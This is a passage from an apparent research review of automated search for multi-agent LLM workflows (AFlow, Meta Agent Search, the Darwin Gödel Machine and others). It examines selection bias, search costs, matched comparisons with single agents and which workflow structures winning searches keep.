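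Chance can explain this gap. An agent chosen in advance, with a true rate of 30.7%, would score at least 38.0% on a random 50 of the exercises about one time in seven. But this agent was the best of many. If 40 working agents had the same true rate and independent scores, the highest score would exceed that rate by 12 to 14 points on average. The real agents used the same model and shared much of their code, which would tend to correlate their scores. A correlation of 0.75 would reduce the average excess to 6 or 7 points, close to the actual gap of 7.3. Many of the agents were also weaker than the winner and had little chance of beating it by luck, which lowers the estimate further.

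Chance is enough to explain the result, but the changes to the agents may also suit the search tasks in particular, because the model that requested them had read logs of failures on those tasks. Running the winner several more times on the same 50 tasks would help to distinguish these explanations. If its score fell to about 30%, the original runs were lucky (the models ran at temperature 1, so their answers varied). If it stayed at 38%, the agent suited those tasks better than the rest of the benchmark. Even then, the fit might be a coincidence and not a result of using the logs.

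The three Polyglot runs had similar results, which is good evidence that the search reliably reaches such scores on its 50 tasks. This doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because picking the highest score biases the result upwards in every run, and averaging over runs doesn't remove that bias.

The SWE-bench search reduced the effect of luck by testing agents on another 140 tasks if they did well on the first 60. Luck on the first 60 could therefore affect only 30% of their final score. But there is no score for the winner on the 300 tasks outside the search, so how much selection still inflates its score is unknown.

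### What the searches spent

The budgets below combine published settings with simple multiplication. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Search | Candidates | Search tasks | Rollouts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTSwarm, MMLU with lying agents | 800 sampled graphs | one per graph | 800 | $5 |
| GEPA, one benchmark | – | varies | 1,800–7,100 | about $14 with GPT-4.1 mini |
| MASS, choice of topology only | 10 | 50–100 | 1,500–3,000 | – |
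| MaAS, MATH | 4 per training question | – | – | $3.38 |
| Meta Agent Search, ARC | 25 | 20 | 2,500 | – |
| AFlow, MATH | 20 | 119 | up to 11,900 | $22.50 |
| AFlow, satellite-image planning | 20 | up to 248 | up to 24,800 | about $44 |
| ScoreFlow, MATH | about 2,900 | about 120 | about 8,700 | – |
| DGM, Polyglot | 80 | 50–60 | up to 4,800 | – |
| DGM, SWE-bench | 80 | 60–200 | 2,500–3,800 | $22,000 |

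Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), who had no part in developing AFlow, ran the $44 search in *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* as a baseline for their own hand-designed system, which plans how to analyse satellite images. They used AFlow's recommended settings, with 20 rounds and five validation runs, and set aside 248 of their 1,244 planning tasks for the search. Each rollout was cheap because the workflows had to list the right tools in the right order without running them. If every workflow ran on all 248 tasks, a rollout cost about 0.2 cents.

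A rollout in the DGM's SWE-bench search cost almost $6, about 3,000 times as much. The price depends mainly on the task and the model, and is a poor measure of the strength of selection. The DGM spent $22,000 and generated four times as many candidates as AFlow, which spent $44. By the formula for independent drafts, the extra candidates add at most two bits of selection. On Polyglot, 60 rollouts cost $5, so scoring all 80 agents on 60 tasks each would have cost no more than $400, plus the cost of editing the agents.

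### Compared with training the weights

The searches use about as many rollouts as some reinforcement learning does. Agrawal and colleagues gave GRPO 24,000 rollouts per task, and the $44 AFlow search may have used slightly more. However, AFlow's search on MATH averages up to 595 rollouts into a single score for each workflow. Its 20 scores carry at most 184 bits, although the logs add more information. In reinforcement learning, 24,000 rewards for right or wrong answers can carry up to 24,000 bits, and training uses them to adjust the probabilities of individual tokens.

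Training a designer's weights can apply much more selection pressure than picking the best of 20 or 80 designs, because small shifts per token add up over a long output. If training shifted the designer by an average of 0.02 bits per token, the shift over a 500-token workflow would total 10 bits, the same as from picking the best of about 2,800 independent drafts. Further training can increase the shift, and the number of drafts doesn't limit it.

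More selection pressure doesn't guarantee a better result. GRPO's 24,000 rollouts raised the HotPotQA score by only one point. A large divergence can also come from changes that don't matter, such as different variable names.

### Selecting whole systems

Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO reward a model for its own outputs. Meta Agent Search and AFlow score the whole workflow, and the models inside it never receive the score. Selection still affects how these models behave, because the search keeps or drops their prompts along with the workflow.

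Suppose a solver gets 70% of the answers right, and a search compares two prompts for a reviewer that can change them:

- The strict reviewer corrects half of the wrong answers but also spoils a quarter of the right ones. The final score is 70 + 15 − 17.5 = 67.5%.
- The lenient reviewer corrects a fifth of the wrong answers and spoils 2% of the right ones. The final score is 70 + 6 − 1.4 = 74.6%.

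Selection favours the lenient reviewer, even though that reviewer corrects fewer errors. Nobody asked for leniency, and neither reviewer had information about the scores. But the preference for leniency is not very reliable. The better workflow would win about seven times out of ten with 20 independent tasks for each version, and nearly nine times out of ten with 119. Effects of one or two points would hardly influence a search of this size.

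The best SWE-bench agent in the DGM provides a real example. One change in its ancestry checks whether the agent's proposed fix is empty or modifies only test files. If so, the agent starts again, up to three attempts in total. An empty fix can't solve the task, so the check can raise the score even if the model gets no better at writing code. When the model retries, the only feedback it receives is that its previous attempt was empty or changed only tests, not its success rate or its rank in the archive.

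A search that scores whole workflows can also keep a useless step because the other steps score well. The workflow that AFlow found for Li and colleagues makes six model calls: it drafts a plan, refines it, verifies the essential tools, combines the three versions, validates the format and formats the result. Its plans included 39% of the essential tools, compared with 40% for a single call that reasons step by step. It scored 0.68 on how closely the order of steps matched the reference, compared with 0.55 for the single call. The call that verifies essential tools may have been useless, or it may have made up for tools that other calls dropped.

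### What the meta agent already knew

All three measures use what the meta agent would write without selection as their baseline, so they leave out the effect of its prior knowledge. That knowledge may shape the workflows more than the search does. Researchers published chain of thought, voting and debate because these methods had raised benchmark scores, and the meta agents learned from text that describes them. If a model proposes a vote in its first draft and the search keeps it, the divergence is zero, even though the idea came from years of selection by people.

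The prompts encourage meta agents to borrow known ideas. Hu and colleagues tell their meta agent that it is "deeply familiar with prompting techniques" and ask it to draw inspiration from academic papers. In AFlow's search on MATH, the first edit added a code tool and brought more than half of the total gain. The program hadn't yet compared any edits, so this part of the gain came from the meta agent's knowledge and the logs it had seen, not from selection among designs.

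The models may also have been trained on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues write that SWE-bench was probably in the training data of the models they used, and they added Polyglot partly because it is less widely known. A model that has memorized some solutions can write an agent that suits them without any information from the search. The calculations would not count this as optimization pressure, and a test set from the same benchmark might not reveal it.

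## Controlled comparisons with single agents and simple baselines

Most of the evidence so far comes from the methods' own developers, who also chose the baselines, implemented them and decided how much to tune them. Comparing results across teams shows that these choices matter a lot. On MATH, with GPT-4o mini running the workflows, Meta Agent Search scored 35.4% in the AFlow experiments, 51.4% in the Weak-for-Strong experiments and 51.7% in the ScoreFlow experiments. The teams used different meta agents and perhaps different problems, but the 16-point spread is larger than ScoreFlow's or Weak-for-Strong's lead over AFlow on the same benchmark.

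Developers also rarely repeat a search, and the systems they compare often make very different numbers of model calls. The winning ARC agent of Meta Agent Search can make 41 calls, while the best hand-designed agent makes five or six. Extra calls can raise a score even when they are arranged simply, as voting did in the DSPy experiments. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) criticize multi-agent research in general for such uneven comparisons. If two systems differ in prompts, tools and computing budget, nobody can tell how much of the difference in their scores comes from their structure.

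### One conversation instead of separate calls

In most workflows found by automated search, every call goes to the same model, and only the instructions and input text differ. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tests whether the calls need to be separate. A program runs the workflow's steps in order within a single conversation. At a review step, for example, the program appends the reviewer's instructions to the conversation and has the same model continue.

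The paper proves that the two versions behave identically if each step gets the same text in both and the model and tools are deterministic. Many workflows don't meet the first condition. For example, when three solvers that are supposed to work independently share one conversation, the second reads the first one's solution and may copy its mistake.

For the experiment, Claude 4 Sonnet designed workflows over 20 rounds of AFlow, and GPT-4o mini ran them. The paper also introduces its own search, OneFlow, which subtracts cost from the score and has a second model trim each proposed design. These are means of three runs, with the cost of answering all six sets of test questions:

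| | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH | HotpotQA | DROP | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, one call | 90.3 | 73.3 | 87.1 | 50.9 | 71.2 | 78.9 | not given |
| AFlow, separate calls | 90.1 | 78.8 | 93.6 | 55.6 | 72.1 | 83.1 | $6.28 |
| AFlow, one conversation | 91.1 | 78.8 | 92.9 | 53.8 | 68.4 | 81.1 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow, separate calls | 91.6 | 81.1 | 93.0 | 53.4 | 73.5 | 81.1 | $2.14 |
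| OneFlow, one conversation | 92.1 | 81.4 | 93.3 | 54.1 | 73.5 | 81.7 | $1.71 |

The paper concludes that running a workflow in one conversation matches or slightly exceeds running it as separate calls. This holds for OneFlow but overstates the results for AFlow, whose workflows scored 0.7 to 3.7 points lower in one conversation on four of the six benchmarks. On HotpotQA, AFlow's workflow fell below a single chain-of-thought call. Averaged over all six benchmarks, AFlow scored 1.2 points lower in one conversation than with separate calls.

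The "single agent" here still carries out every step of a searched workflow, so the result is not evidence against searching. Even when run in one conversation, AFlow's workflows averaged 2.4 points more than the single call. The study's simple baselines also have problems. A vote over five answers scored 37.7% on MATH, 13 points less than one chain-of-thought answer, which suggests a fault in how the program extracted or counted the answers. Another baseline, MultiPersona, has exactly the same mean as chain of thought on five of the six benchmarks, probably because of a copying error.

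The saving from using one conversation depends on caching. A language model computes intermediate values for every token it reads, and a server can store them in a KV cache so that the model processes only the new tokens when the conversation continues. Suppose a question has 300 tokens, and each of three steps adds 50 tokens of instructions and produces 200 tokens of output. If every step is a separate call that receives all the earlier text, the model reads 350, 600 and 850 tokens, or 1,800 in total. In one conversation with a cache, it processes 350, 50 and 50 new input tokens, or 450 in total.

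The dollar figures for one conversation are estimates that assume cached text is free. GPT-4o mini runs on OpenAI's servers, so the paper calculated the costs from the finished conversations, counting each token once. A provider that only discounts cached text would charge more. The paper also measured speed on its own installation of Qwen-3 8B, where AFlow's workflow for HumanEval took 53.5 seconds per problem in one conversation and 55.0 with separate calls. OneFlow's workflow slowed from 4.3 seconds with separate calls to 4.8 in one conversation. The model tends to write longer answers in a conversation, which offsets some of the saving. Chain of thought solved 83.5% of the problems and took 2.6 seconds per problem, while AFlow's workflow with separate calls solved 86.8% and took 21 times as long.

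OneFlow's larger saving doesn't depend on caching. With separate calls, its workflows matched the average accuracy of AFlow's at about a third of the cost, which means that much of what AFlow had built was unnecessary.

A cache works only for the model that produced it, so the approach is limited to workflows whose agents all use the same model. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* reports a pilot in which AFlow could mix GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The mixed workflows beat the best single-model result on only two of the six benchmarks, by 0.1 and 0.4 points. The pilot tested only one pair of models with one search method, and a pair with more complementary strengths could do better.

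### What Meta Agent Search gains and when it pays back

In El and colleagues' test of the archive, Meta Agent Search did worst on average when the meta agent saw every earlier design. The scores for each task also show how much searching gained over simply using the best starting agent:

| Benchmark | Best starting agent | All earlier designs shown | Only starting agents shown | Seven best designs shown |
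|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The published version of Meta Agent Search, which puts all earlier designs in the prompt, gained 3.2 points over the best starting agent. In Hu and colleagues' own runs, the average lead over the best hand-designed agent on these four benchmarks was 8.7 points. Most of the harm from including earlier designs appears on MGSM, where results also varied widely between runs. The averages for the 15 best designs of each search are firmer evidence because they don't depend on a single winner. On the questions that guided the search, these designs averaged 44.0% when the meta agent saw every earlier design and 51.2% when it saw only the starting agents.

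A search produces dozens of agents but normally keeps only one. If the agents were good at different questions, a program could keep several and pick one for each question. El and colleagues compared which questions each agent answered correctly and found that the agents mostly succeeded on the same ones, especially when the meta agent built on the best designs so far. The agents collectively solved the most questions when the search showed the meta agent only the starting agents.

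The cosine similarity that El and colleagues use needs careful interpretation because it also rises with accuracy. Two agents whose successes are unrelated have an expected similarity of about 0.81 if each solves 81% of the questions, but about 0.25 if each solves 25%. El and colleagues acknowledge this and report similar trends when they instead count the questions on which two agents differ.

The designed agents also cost more per question than the starting agents, on top of the cost of the search. El and colleagues count a search as having paid for itself once the total cost per correct answer, design included, drops below that of the best starting agent. Let `C₀` be the cost of the search, `c_d` and `a_d` the designed agent's cost per question and accuracy, and `c_s` and `a_s` the same figures for the starting agent. The number of questions needed is then:

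`n = C₀ / (a_d · c_s / a_s − c_d)`

Suppose the starting agent costs $0.0010 per question and solves 60%, the designed agent costs $0.0011 and solves 72%, and the search cost $1.50. At the starting agent's price per correct answer, 72% accuracy would cost $0.0012 per question. The designed agent costs $0.0001 less than that, so the search pays for itself after 15,000 questions. If the designed agent cost $0.0013 per question, the search would never pay for itself.

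In the experiments, only the version that ignored earlier designs broke even, at around 15,000 questions on DROP and MMLU. At no scale did that version break even on the other two benchmarks, or the published version on any of the four.

This standard is strict because it values a correct answer at no more than its price. Running the cheaper agent on more questions doesn't fix the ones it gets wrong. If each correct answer in the example were worth one cent to the user, the designed agent's extra correct answers would cover the cost of the search after about 1,400 questions. A search could pay off much sooner for a company with valuable questions and a reliable gain in accuracy, but on GPQA there was hardly any gain.

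### Fixed teams under matched budgets

Kim and colleagues did not search for workflows. They compared a single agent with four fixed kinds of team:

- Independent agents work alone, and a last step joins their outputs without a vote.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator gives out subtasks and checks the results.
- In a decentralized team, the agents debate with one another.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents exchange messages.

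All used the same tools and task prompts. The tests covered nine models, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks that require many steps and tool calls, for a total of 260 combinations. The table gives average percentages of tasks solved, in order of the single agent's score:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on web pages) | 31.8 | 34.7 (decentralized) | about 21 (independent) |
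| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | 27.8 (centralized) |
| Finance-Agent (a junior analyst's tasks) | 34.9 | 63.1 (centralized) | about 55 (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | 44.4 (independent) |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | 17.0 (independent) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 66.4 (decentralized) | about 56 (independent) |

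On average, the teams scored 0.3% lower than the single agent, with differences ranging from −70.0% to +80.8%. The runs show that the extremes differ because only some tasks had work worth dividing. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the diorite and crafts the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and only the third agent did any necessary work. In the finance tasks, one agent could read the news while others went through company filings and operations.

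Kim and colleagues equalized only the maximum number of reasoning rounds, and the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agents. This strengthens the negative results, since teams often did worse despite doing more computation. However, part of the finance result may come from the teams reading and writing more.

Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The table fits this only roughly, because the decentralized team helped a little on WorkBench, where the single agent solved 62.9%. The threshold is also a ratio of two regression coefficients, and the numerator is not statistically distinguishable from zero. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, each combination ran on only 20 tasks, so small differences there are weak evidence.

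The experiment shows that a team chosen without regard to the task is a poor choice, but not how well a search would choose. AFlow starts from a single call and could keep it for crafting while building a team for finance, if its validation scores are accurate enough to identify the better option for each task. Few groups can run a matched comparison on this scale. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) calls such evaluations computationally prohibitive for academic groups, and most of Kim's team works at Google.

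### Equal thinking budgets for reasoning models

Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a single call can already try an approach, criticize it and start again. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and fixed teams the same limit on these thinking tokens, which the calls within a team had to share. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and two versions of Gemini 2.5, all from 2025. The test questions came from FRAMES and the four-step part of MuSiQue, and each requires combining several facts. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, a separate call worked on each step, and a last call wrote the answer.

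These are average accuracies over the eight combinations of model and dataset:

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Parallel roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 36.5 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 38.1 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 39.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.3 |

With a limit of 100 tokens, no system can reason properly. From 500 tokens on, the single agent has the best average, though its lead over debate and parallel roles nearly disappears at 10,000. The single agent also tends to stop well before the limit. On MuSiQue with a 1,000-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed about half as much thinking text on its own as in the sequential team.

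Debate did best with the strongest model on the harder dataset. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 47.0% of the MuSiQue questions through debate with 5,000 tokens and 41.9% alone. A longer prompt that told the single agent to list and weigh possible interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%. Comparing debate only with the lightly prompted single agent would have overstated the benefit of a second agent, since the longer prompt achieved most of the same gain.

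Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect single agents to win. Let `Y` be the right answer, `C` everything the single agent can read, and `M` the messages that pass between the agents in a team. Since the agents write `M` from `C`, the messages can't contain more information about the answer:

`I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)`

Here `I` is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A perfect reasoner would therefore do at least as well with `C` as with `M`.

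The inequality is correct, but it limits only the information available to a model, not the computation needed to use it. In the pet problem from MGSM, the solution "348" adds no information to the question, yet receiving it makes a model more likely to answer correctly. Many workflows also pass the original question along with the messages, so they lose no information. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that real models use long or messy contexts imperfectly, and they predict that teams of agents will match single agents when this problem becomes severe enough.

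### Do harder tasks need workflows?

Defenders of workflows can reply that the tasks in these comparisons are too easy to benefit from being divided. Guo and colleagues surveyed the evaluations of 20 workflow-design methods and counted 121 uses of datasets. In 85 of these, the dataset consisted of single maths questions, short factual questions or small coding exercises, which a capable agent can solve in one go. Only 16 involved tools or an interactive environment.

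They then compared a generated workflow with a single agent at equal compute, using the untrained model Qwen3-VL-8B for both. On 200 questions from MMLongBench-Doc, each about one long document, the workflow scored 40.5% and the single agent 48.0%. On 200 questions about financial documents from DocFinQA, the scores were 33.0% and 38.0%. Either gap could be due to chance, but both favour the single agent.

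The result reversed on a harder version of MMLongBench-Doc, where the workflow scored 51.6% and the single agent 12.3%. Guo and colleagues make datasets harder by fixed rules, of which there are three:

- Several questions about the same document become one task.
- Several questions, each with its own document, become one task.
- A single question comes with its own document and several irrelevant ones.

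This makes the tasks harder and also builds in the kind of division that workflows are good at, much as the finance tasks did naturally. The single agent now faces more material than it can use effectively at once, and any question in a bundle that it leaves unanswered scores zero, whereas a workflow can give each question and document to a separate call.

The workflow's score rose by 11 points on the supposedly harder version, so the two versions aren't directly comparable. The questions came from different samples, and the scoring gives partial credit for partly correct text in bundled questions, which may explain some of the rise. Both systems were scored the same way on the harder version, so the 39-point gap between them is still meaningful. Guo and colleagues treat the reversal as proof that such cases exist, but don't claim to know how common they are.

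The comparison on bundled questions lacks a much simpler baseline, in which a short loop gives the single agent one question and its document at a time. This would restore the original task, on which the single agent beat the workflow. The loop is itself a small workflow, but finding it doesn't require automated search.

Tran and Kiela tested whether harder input favours a team of agents by damaging the MuSiQue text given to Qwen3-30B, while keeping the budget at 1,000 thinking tokens. When they replaced 30% of the text's tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70% the sequential team was clearly better. Masking 70% of the tokens also favoured the team. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics hurt both, and the single agent kept a smaller lead. The team therefore won only when the damage was severe, which is far from the conditions on the benchmarks that most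 searches use.

The fullest comparison with models from 2026 is in Guo and colleagues' main experiments, which cover 12 datasets made harder by the same rules. These are average scores before any training, again at equal compute:

| Model | Single agent | Single agent with tools and skills | Workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.4 | 20.7 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11.9 | 30.8 | 47.5 |

Giving the bare single agent tools and skills (stored instructions for particular kinds of work) closes just over half of the gap between it and the workflow. The workflow still leads by 11 to 17 points, and these tasks, too, mostly combine questions that a simple loop could separate.

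## Which structures the searches propose and keep

A winning workflow may include a voting step because voting scored well, or because the meta agent put one in nearly every workflow it wrote. Telling which requires a record of the rejected designs, but most papers report little beyond the winning workflow.

AFlow's log for MATH is an exception. At least 14 of its 18 edits involve ensembles, which generate several solutions and choose among them, but only three of those 14 scored higher than their parent. Two of the few remaining edits also beat their parent, including the one that added the code tool. The meta agent may have proposed ensembles so often because Zhang and colleagues named them in its prompt, but one search is too small a sample to settle this.

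### A record of 28,568 workflows

In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, Cadet, Cheng and colleagues completed 1,701 AFlow searches and kept every workflow, including the failures. GPT-5.4 was the meta agent, and two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, ran the workflows. The tasks came from Enigmata, a collection of puzzles such as Sudoku and magic squares whose answers a program can check exactly. The workflows had no tools, so they couldn't run code, which had helped AFlow so much on MATH and MBPP.

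Each search covered one puzzle type at one difficulty level, ran for 20 rounds, and tested every workflow once on the same 20 puzzles. The searches covered 30 puzzle types, but no workflow solved any puzzle from four of them, all of which involve sliding tiles. Removing those four types and the workflows that could not run left 28,568 workflows from 1,465 searches on the other 26 types.

The meta agent built each workflow from six operators and could use at most 20 model calls per puzzle. The last column gives the number of calls with three workers and two rounds (for Sequential, two prompts and two rounds):

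| Operator | How it works | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Each call receives the previous call's output | 4 |
| Star | Workers solve the puzzle in isolation, and one call combines their answers | 4 |
| SharedMemory | Workers take turns reading a document and adding to it, and a last call answers from it | 7 |
| Debate | Workers read one another's proposals and revise their own, and a last call answers | 7 |
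| StarWithCoordinator | A coordinator reads the workers' answers after each round and gives new instructions | 8 |
| DebateWithModerator | A moderator comments after each round of debate, and its last comment is the answer | 8 |

Every call also receives the original puzzle. The shared document is slow because each of its seven calls has to wait for the previous one. The workers in a debate can run in parallel, so they finish in three stages. A debate with one round is the same as Star, since the workers have nothing to read yet.

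### Common designs and successful designs

Most workflows combine operators, so the shares below add up to more than 100%. The costs are for running a workflow on 20 puzzles:

| Operator | Share of workflows | Mean score with it | Mean score without it | Mean cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 47.2% | 0.14 | 0.19 | $0.14 |
| Star | 44.5% | 0.16 | 0.17 | $0.13 |
| Debate | 22.3% | 0.18 | 0.17 | $0.13 |
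| SharedMemory | 20.8% | 0.23 | 0.15 | $0.25 |
| DebateWithModerator | 11.8% | 0.19 | 0.16 | $0.19 |
| StarWithCoordinator | 8.8% | 0.16 | 0.17 | $0.24 |

The meta agent used Star more than twice as often as the shared document, although workflows with the shared document scored higher on average. This may be partly because the agent's instructions describe all six operators but give worked code for only Sequential, Star and Debate, the three most common.

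The most frequent combination, in 16.0% of workflows, was Star followed by Sequential, typically a draft and then a check. It averaged 0.14, compared with 0.15 for Star alone. The gap was larger for the shared document, which averaged 0.25 alone and 0.18 with a sequential step after it. The extra step may not have caused the lower averages, because the meta agent may add steps mainly on puzzles where nothing has worked so far, and these averages don't adjust for puzzle type.

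These shares count every proposal from every round, so the many low-scoring designs among them don't show that the searches select badly. Suppose each workflow a meta agent proposes has an independent 20% chance of including a shared document, and workflows with one always beat those without. Then 99% of 20-round searches would produce at least one workflow with a shared document, so 99% of the winners would have one, although only 20% of all workflows would.

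Measuring the effect of selection would require the same shares for the winning workflows, or for those that AFlow chose as parents, but Cadet and colleagues do not report these. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) analyzes only the best workflow that each search had retained at iterations 3, 6, 9 and 11. Comparing proposed and retained workflows from the same searches would show how much selection changes the mix of structures.

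A search also can't keep a structure it never proposes. Cadet and colleagues show the full history of one search, on puzzles about following directions. It tried Sequential, Star and Debate individually for six rounds, then moved on to pairs. Its best workflow, in round 16, solved 90% of the puzzles. The search apparently never tried the shared-document structure, so it is unknown whether that would have done better.

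### Testing the patterns on other searches

Cadet and colleagues used another language-model agent to find patterns in the corpus. Over 300 trials, the agent revised a script that predicts a workflow's score from features it measures, such as the workflow's first operator or the length of its prompts. A penalty for each extra feature kept the number of features small.

The researchers assigned 69.4% of the workflows to training, 15.0% to comparing versions of the script and 15.6% to the final test, keeping all workflows from the same search in the same group. Each workflow is an edit of an earlier one, so splitting up the searches would have put near-copies in different groups.

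Structural features alone explained 52% of the variation in validation scores, and adding prompt features raised this to 64%. The script could also use the puzzle's family and difficulty, so the workflow's design doesn't account for all of the explained variation.

For the final test, the researchers compared the mean scores of workflows with and without a feature, separately for each puzzle type. For prompt length and placeholders, they split the workflows at the median. (A placeholder is a slot that the program fills in, for example with the puzzle or another worker's answer.) The table gives the median difference across puzzle types:

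| Feature | Training searches | Held-out searches | Held-out types with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with Star | −0.036 | −0.045 | 4 of 12 |
| Contains a shared document | +0.072 | +0.135 | 6 of 10 |
| Longer prompts | +0.073 | +0.118 | 6 of 13 |
| More placeholders | +0.102 | +0.059 | 7 of 13 |

On a set of 20 puzzles, a difference of −0.045 is about one puzzle and +0.135 is nearly three.

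For the ten puzzle types that could be compared, the median benefit of the shared document was almost the same on the held-out searches (0.135) as in training (0.138). The other three types were dropped because too few of their held-out workflows fell into one of the two groups. All three had shown modest effects in training, so dropping them makes the median benefit appear to double from the training figure of 0.072, which covers all 13 types. That figure is the better estimate for the full set.

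In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, workflows with a shared document had an advantage of 0.135 over all workflows without one, including plain sequential chains, which averaged 0.09. The abstract presents this as an advantage over debate, but the gap with debate was smaller, with overall averages of 0.23 for shared documents and 0.18 for debate.

For each puzzle type and difficulty, the held-out searches used the same 20 puzzles as the training searches, so the result shows that the patterns recur when the search runs again, but not that they hold for new puzzles. Cadet and colleagues tested 70 contrasts and report no correction for multiple tests. If none of the effects were real, three or four would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the prompt-length result, which had the same direction in the training and held-out searches for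 all 13 puzzle types. It is harder to rule out for Star, where the evidence was weakest and one puzzle type showed a benefit of 0.147 in the held-out searches.

### Other explanations for the contrasts

None of these contrasts comes from an experiment that changed only one feature of the workflow. GPT-5.4 had the earlier scores when it selected which features to combine.

The search round could also explain the effect of longer prompts, because later workflows tend to descend from better parents. An early version of the feature-finding agent used the round number to predict scores until Cadet and colleagues hid the number from it. But if prompts grow as the meta agent edits them, their length still roughly indicates the round. Comparing workflows from the same round, or each workflow with its parent, would be a better test.

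The features also overlap. Worker prompts can use four kinds of placeholder in SharedMemory but only one in Star, so the placeholder count partly indicates whether a workflow has a shared document. A workflow that starts with Star also uses some of its 20 calls before a shared document could begin, so part of the penalty for Star may come from having fewer calls left for one.

A shared document (SharedMemory) uses nearly twice as much computation as Star or Debate. This could explain some of its advantage, but StarWithCoordinator uses about as much and averages only 0.16. What the model reads on each call probably matters too. Each worker in SharedMemory continues from everything written so far, much as a single agent would in one long conversation. SharedMemory's success would then fit the controlled comparisons, in which single agents often did as well as teams.

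Selection alone can produce a contrast, because the comparison pools the easy, medium and hard versions of each puzzle type. A search builds on what worked on an easy version, but it has no basis for keeping any structure on a hard version where every workflow scores zero. A structure that helps slightly on easy puzzles would therefore become more common there, and both the easier puzzles and the structure's own effect would raise its average score.

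The researchers chose the 13 puzzle types from 26, keeping only those for which a statistical model could predict validation scores from the workflows' features. This removed types on which almost every workflow fails, but also any on which design makes no predictable difference, so the typical effect of design is probably smaller across all 26 than across these 13.

The corpus also does not show that these workflows beat a single agent with the same budget, because the single-agent baselines made one call per puzzle, while a workflow could make 20. On the direction-following puzzles, Cadet and colleagues report an increase from 10% with GPT-5.4 to a mean of 89% with workflows. Another table in the paper gives a mean of 56% over all workflows, so the 89% may average only the best workflow from each search. On Sudoku, the mean over all workflows was 30%, the same as one call to GPT-5.4-nano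 and below the 55% for one call to GPT-5.4-mini. The average Sudoku workflow was therefore no better than a single call, and any benefit came from finding the exceptional ones, the best of which solved all 20 puzzles.

### What the winners look like

The winners of other searches show which structures survive selection, though not how often the search proposed them. A dash means that the structure plays no notable part in the design:

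| Search | Repeated attempts | Vote or choice | Review or repair | Tools | Stopping or removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search, ARC | Five programs | Ranking by examples solved | Feedback and three rewrites | Tests on example grids | – |
| AFlow, MATH | Four solutions | A call picks the most consistent | – | Python code | – |
| AFlow, MBPP | Three programs | A call picks one | Up to four repairs | A test case | Repair only after a failed test |
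| MASS, MATH | Nine solvers | Most consistent answer | No debate | – | – |
| GPTSwarm, with lying agents | Several agents | Majority vote | – | – | Removes links |
| MaAS | Varies by question | Varies | Varies | Varies | Early exit |
| DGM, SWE-bench | Several attempts | Another model call picks the best | Later attempts take earlier ones into account | More precise file viewing and editing | – |

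In almost every row, the workflow makes several attempts and then chooses among them. This can raise accuracy with a frozen model, since the model may succeed on one attempt and fail on another. But people also built voting or aggregation into many of these search spaces, and meta agents readily propose them. The winning designs use this structure for both reasons, and only its frequency among the rejected designs could help separate them.

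Review helps less consistently. In the ARC and MBPP winners, the program runs a candidate solution, and the result shows whether it needs repair. In an AFlow search on GSM8K, one edit added a reviewer that changed answers without further reasoning, and accuracy fell. But Meta Agent Search produced agents that scored well even though their critics had no test results, so review without outside evidence doesn't always hurt.

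Early exit appears in the only search in the table that penalizes token use. When a search scores accuracy alone, a shorter workflow has an advantage only if the extra calls make the answers worse, as the lying agents did in GPTSwarm.

Counting structures by the names of their components can be misleading. One of AFlow's workflows for MBPP has an extra call that writes three to five new test cases, and Zhang and colleagues compare it to AlphaCodium, a hand-designed system that generates and runs tests. In the published code, however, the testing operator seems to run only the test supplied with the problem. The workflow adds the new tests to the problem text, where they can influence a repair. The best MBPP workflow does not include this call.

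### What a score is able to select

The designs above improve the answer to the current task, possibly because of how these searches measure performance. This is an inference from the searches' procedures, and no experiment in the sources tests it directly.

AFlow runs a workflow on each problem separately, scores each answer and averages the scores. A structure can therefore raise the average only if it improves the answer within a single run.

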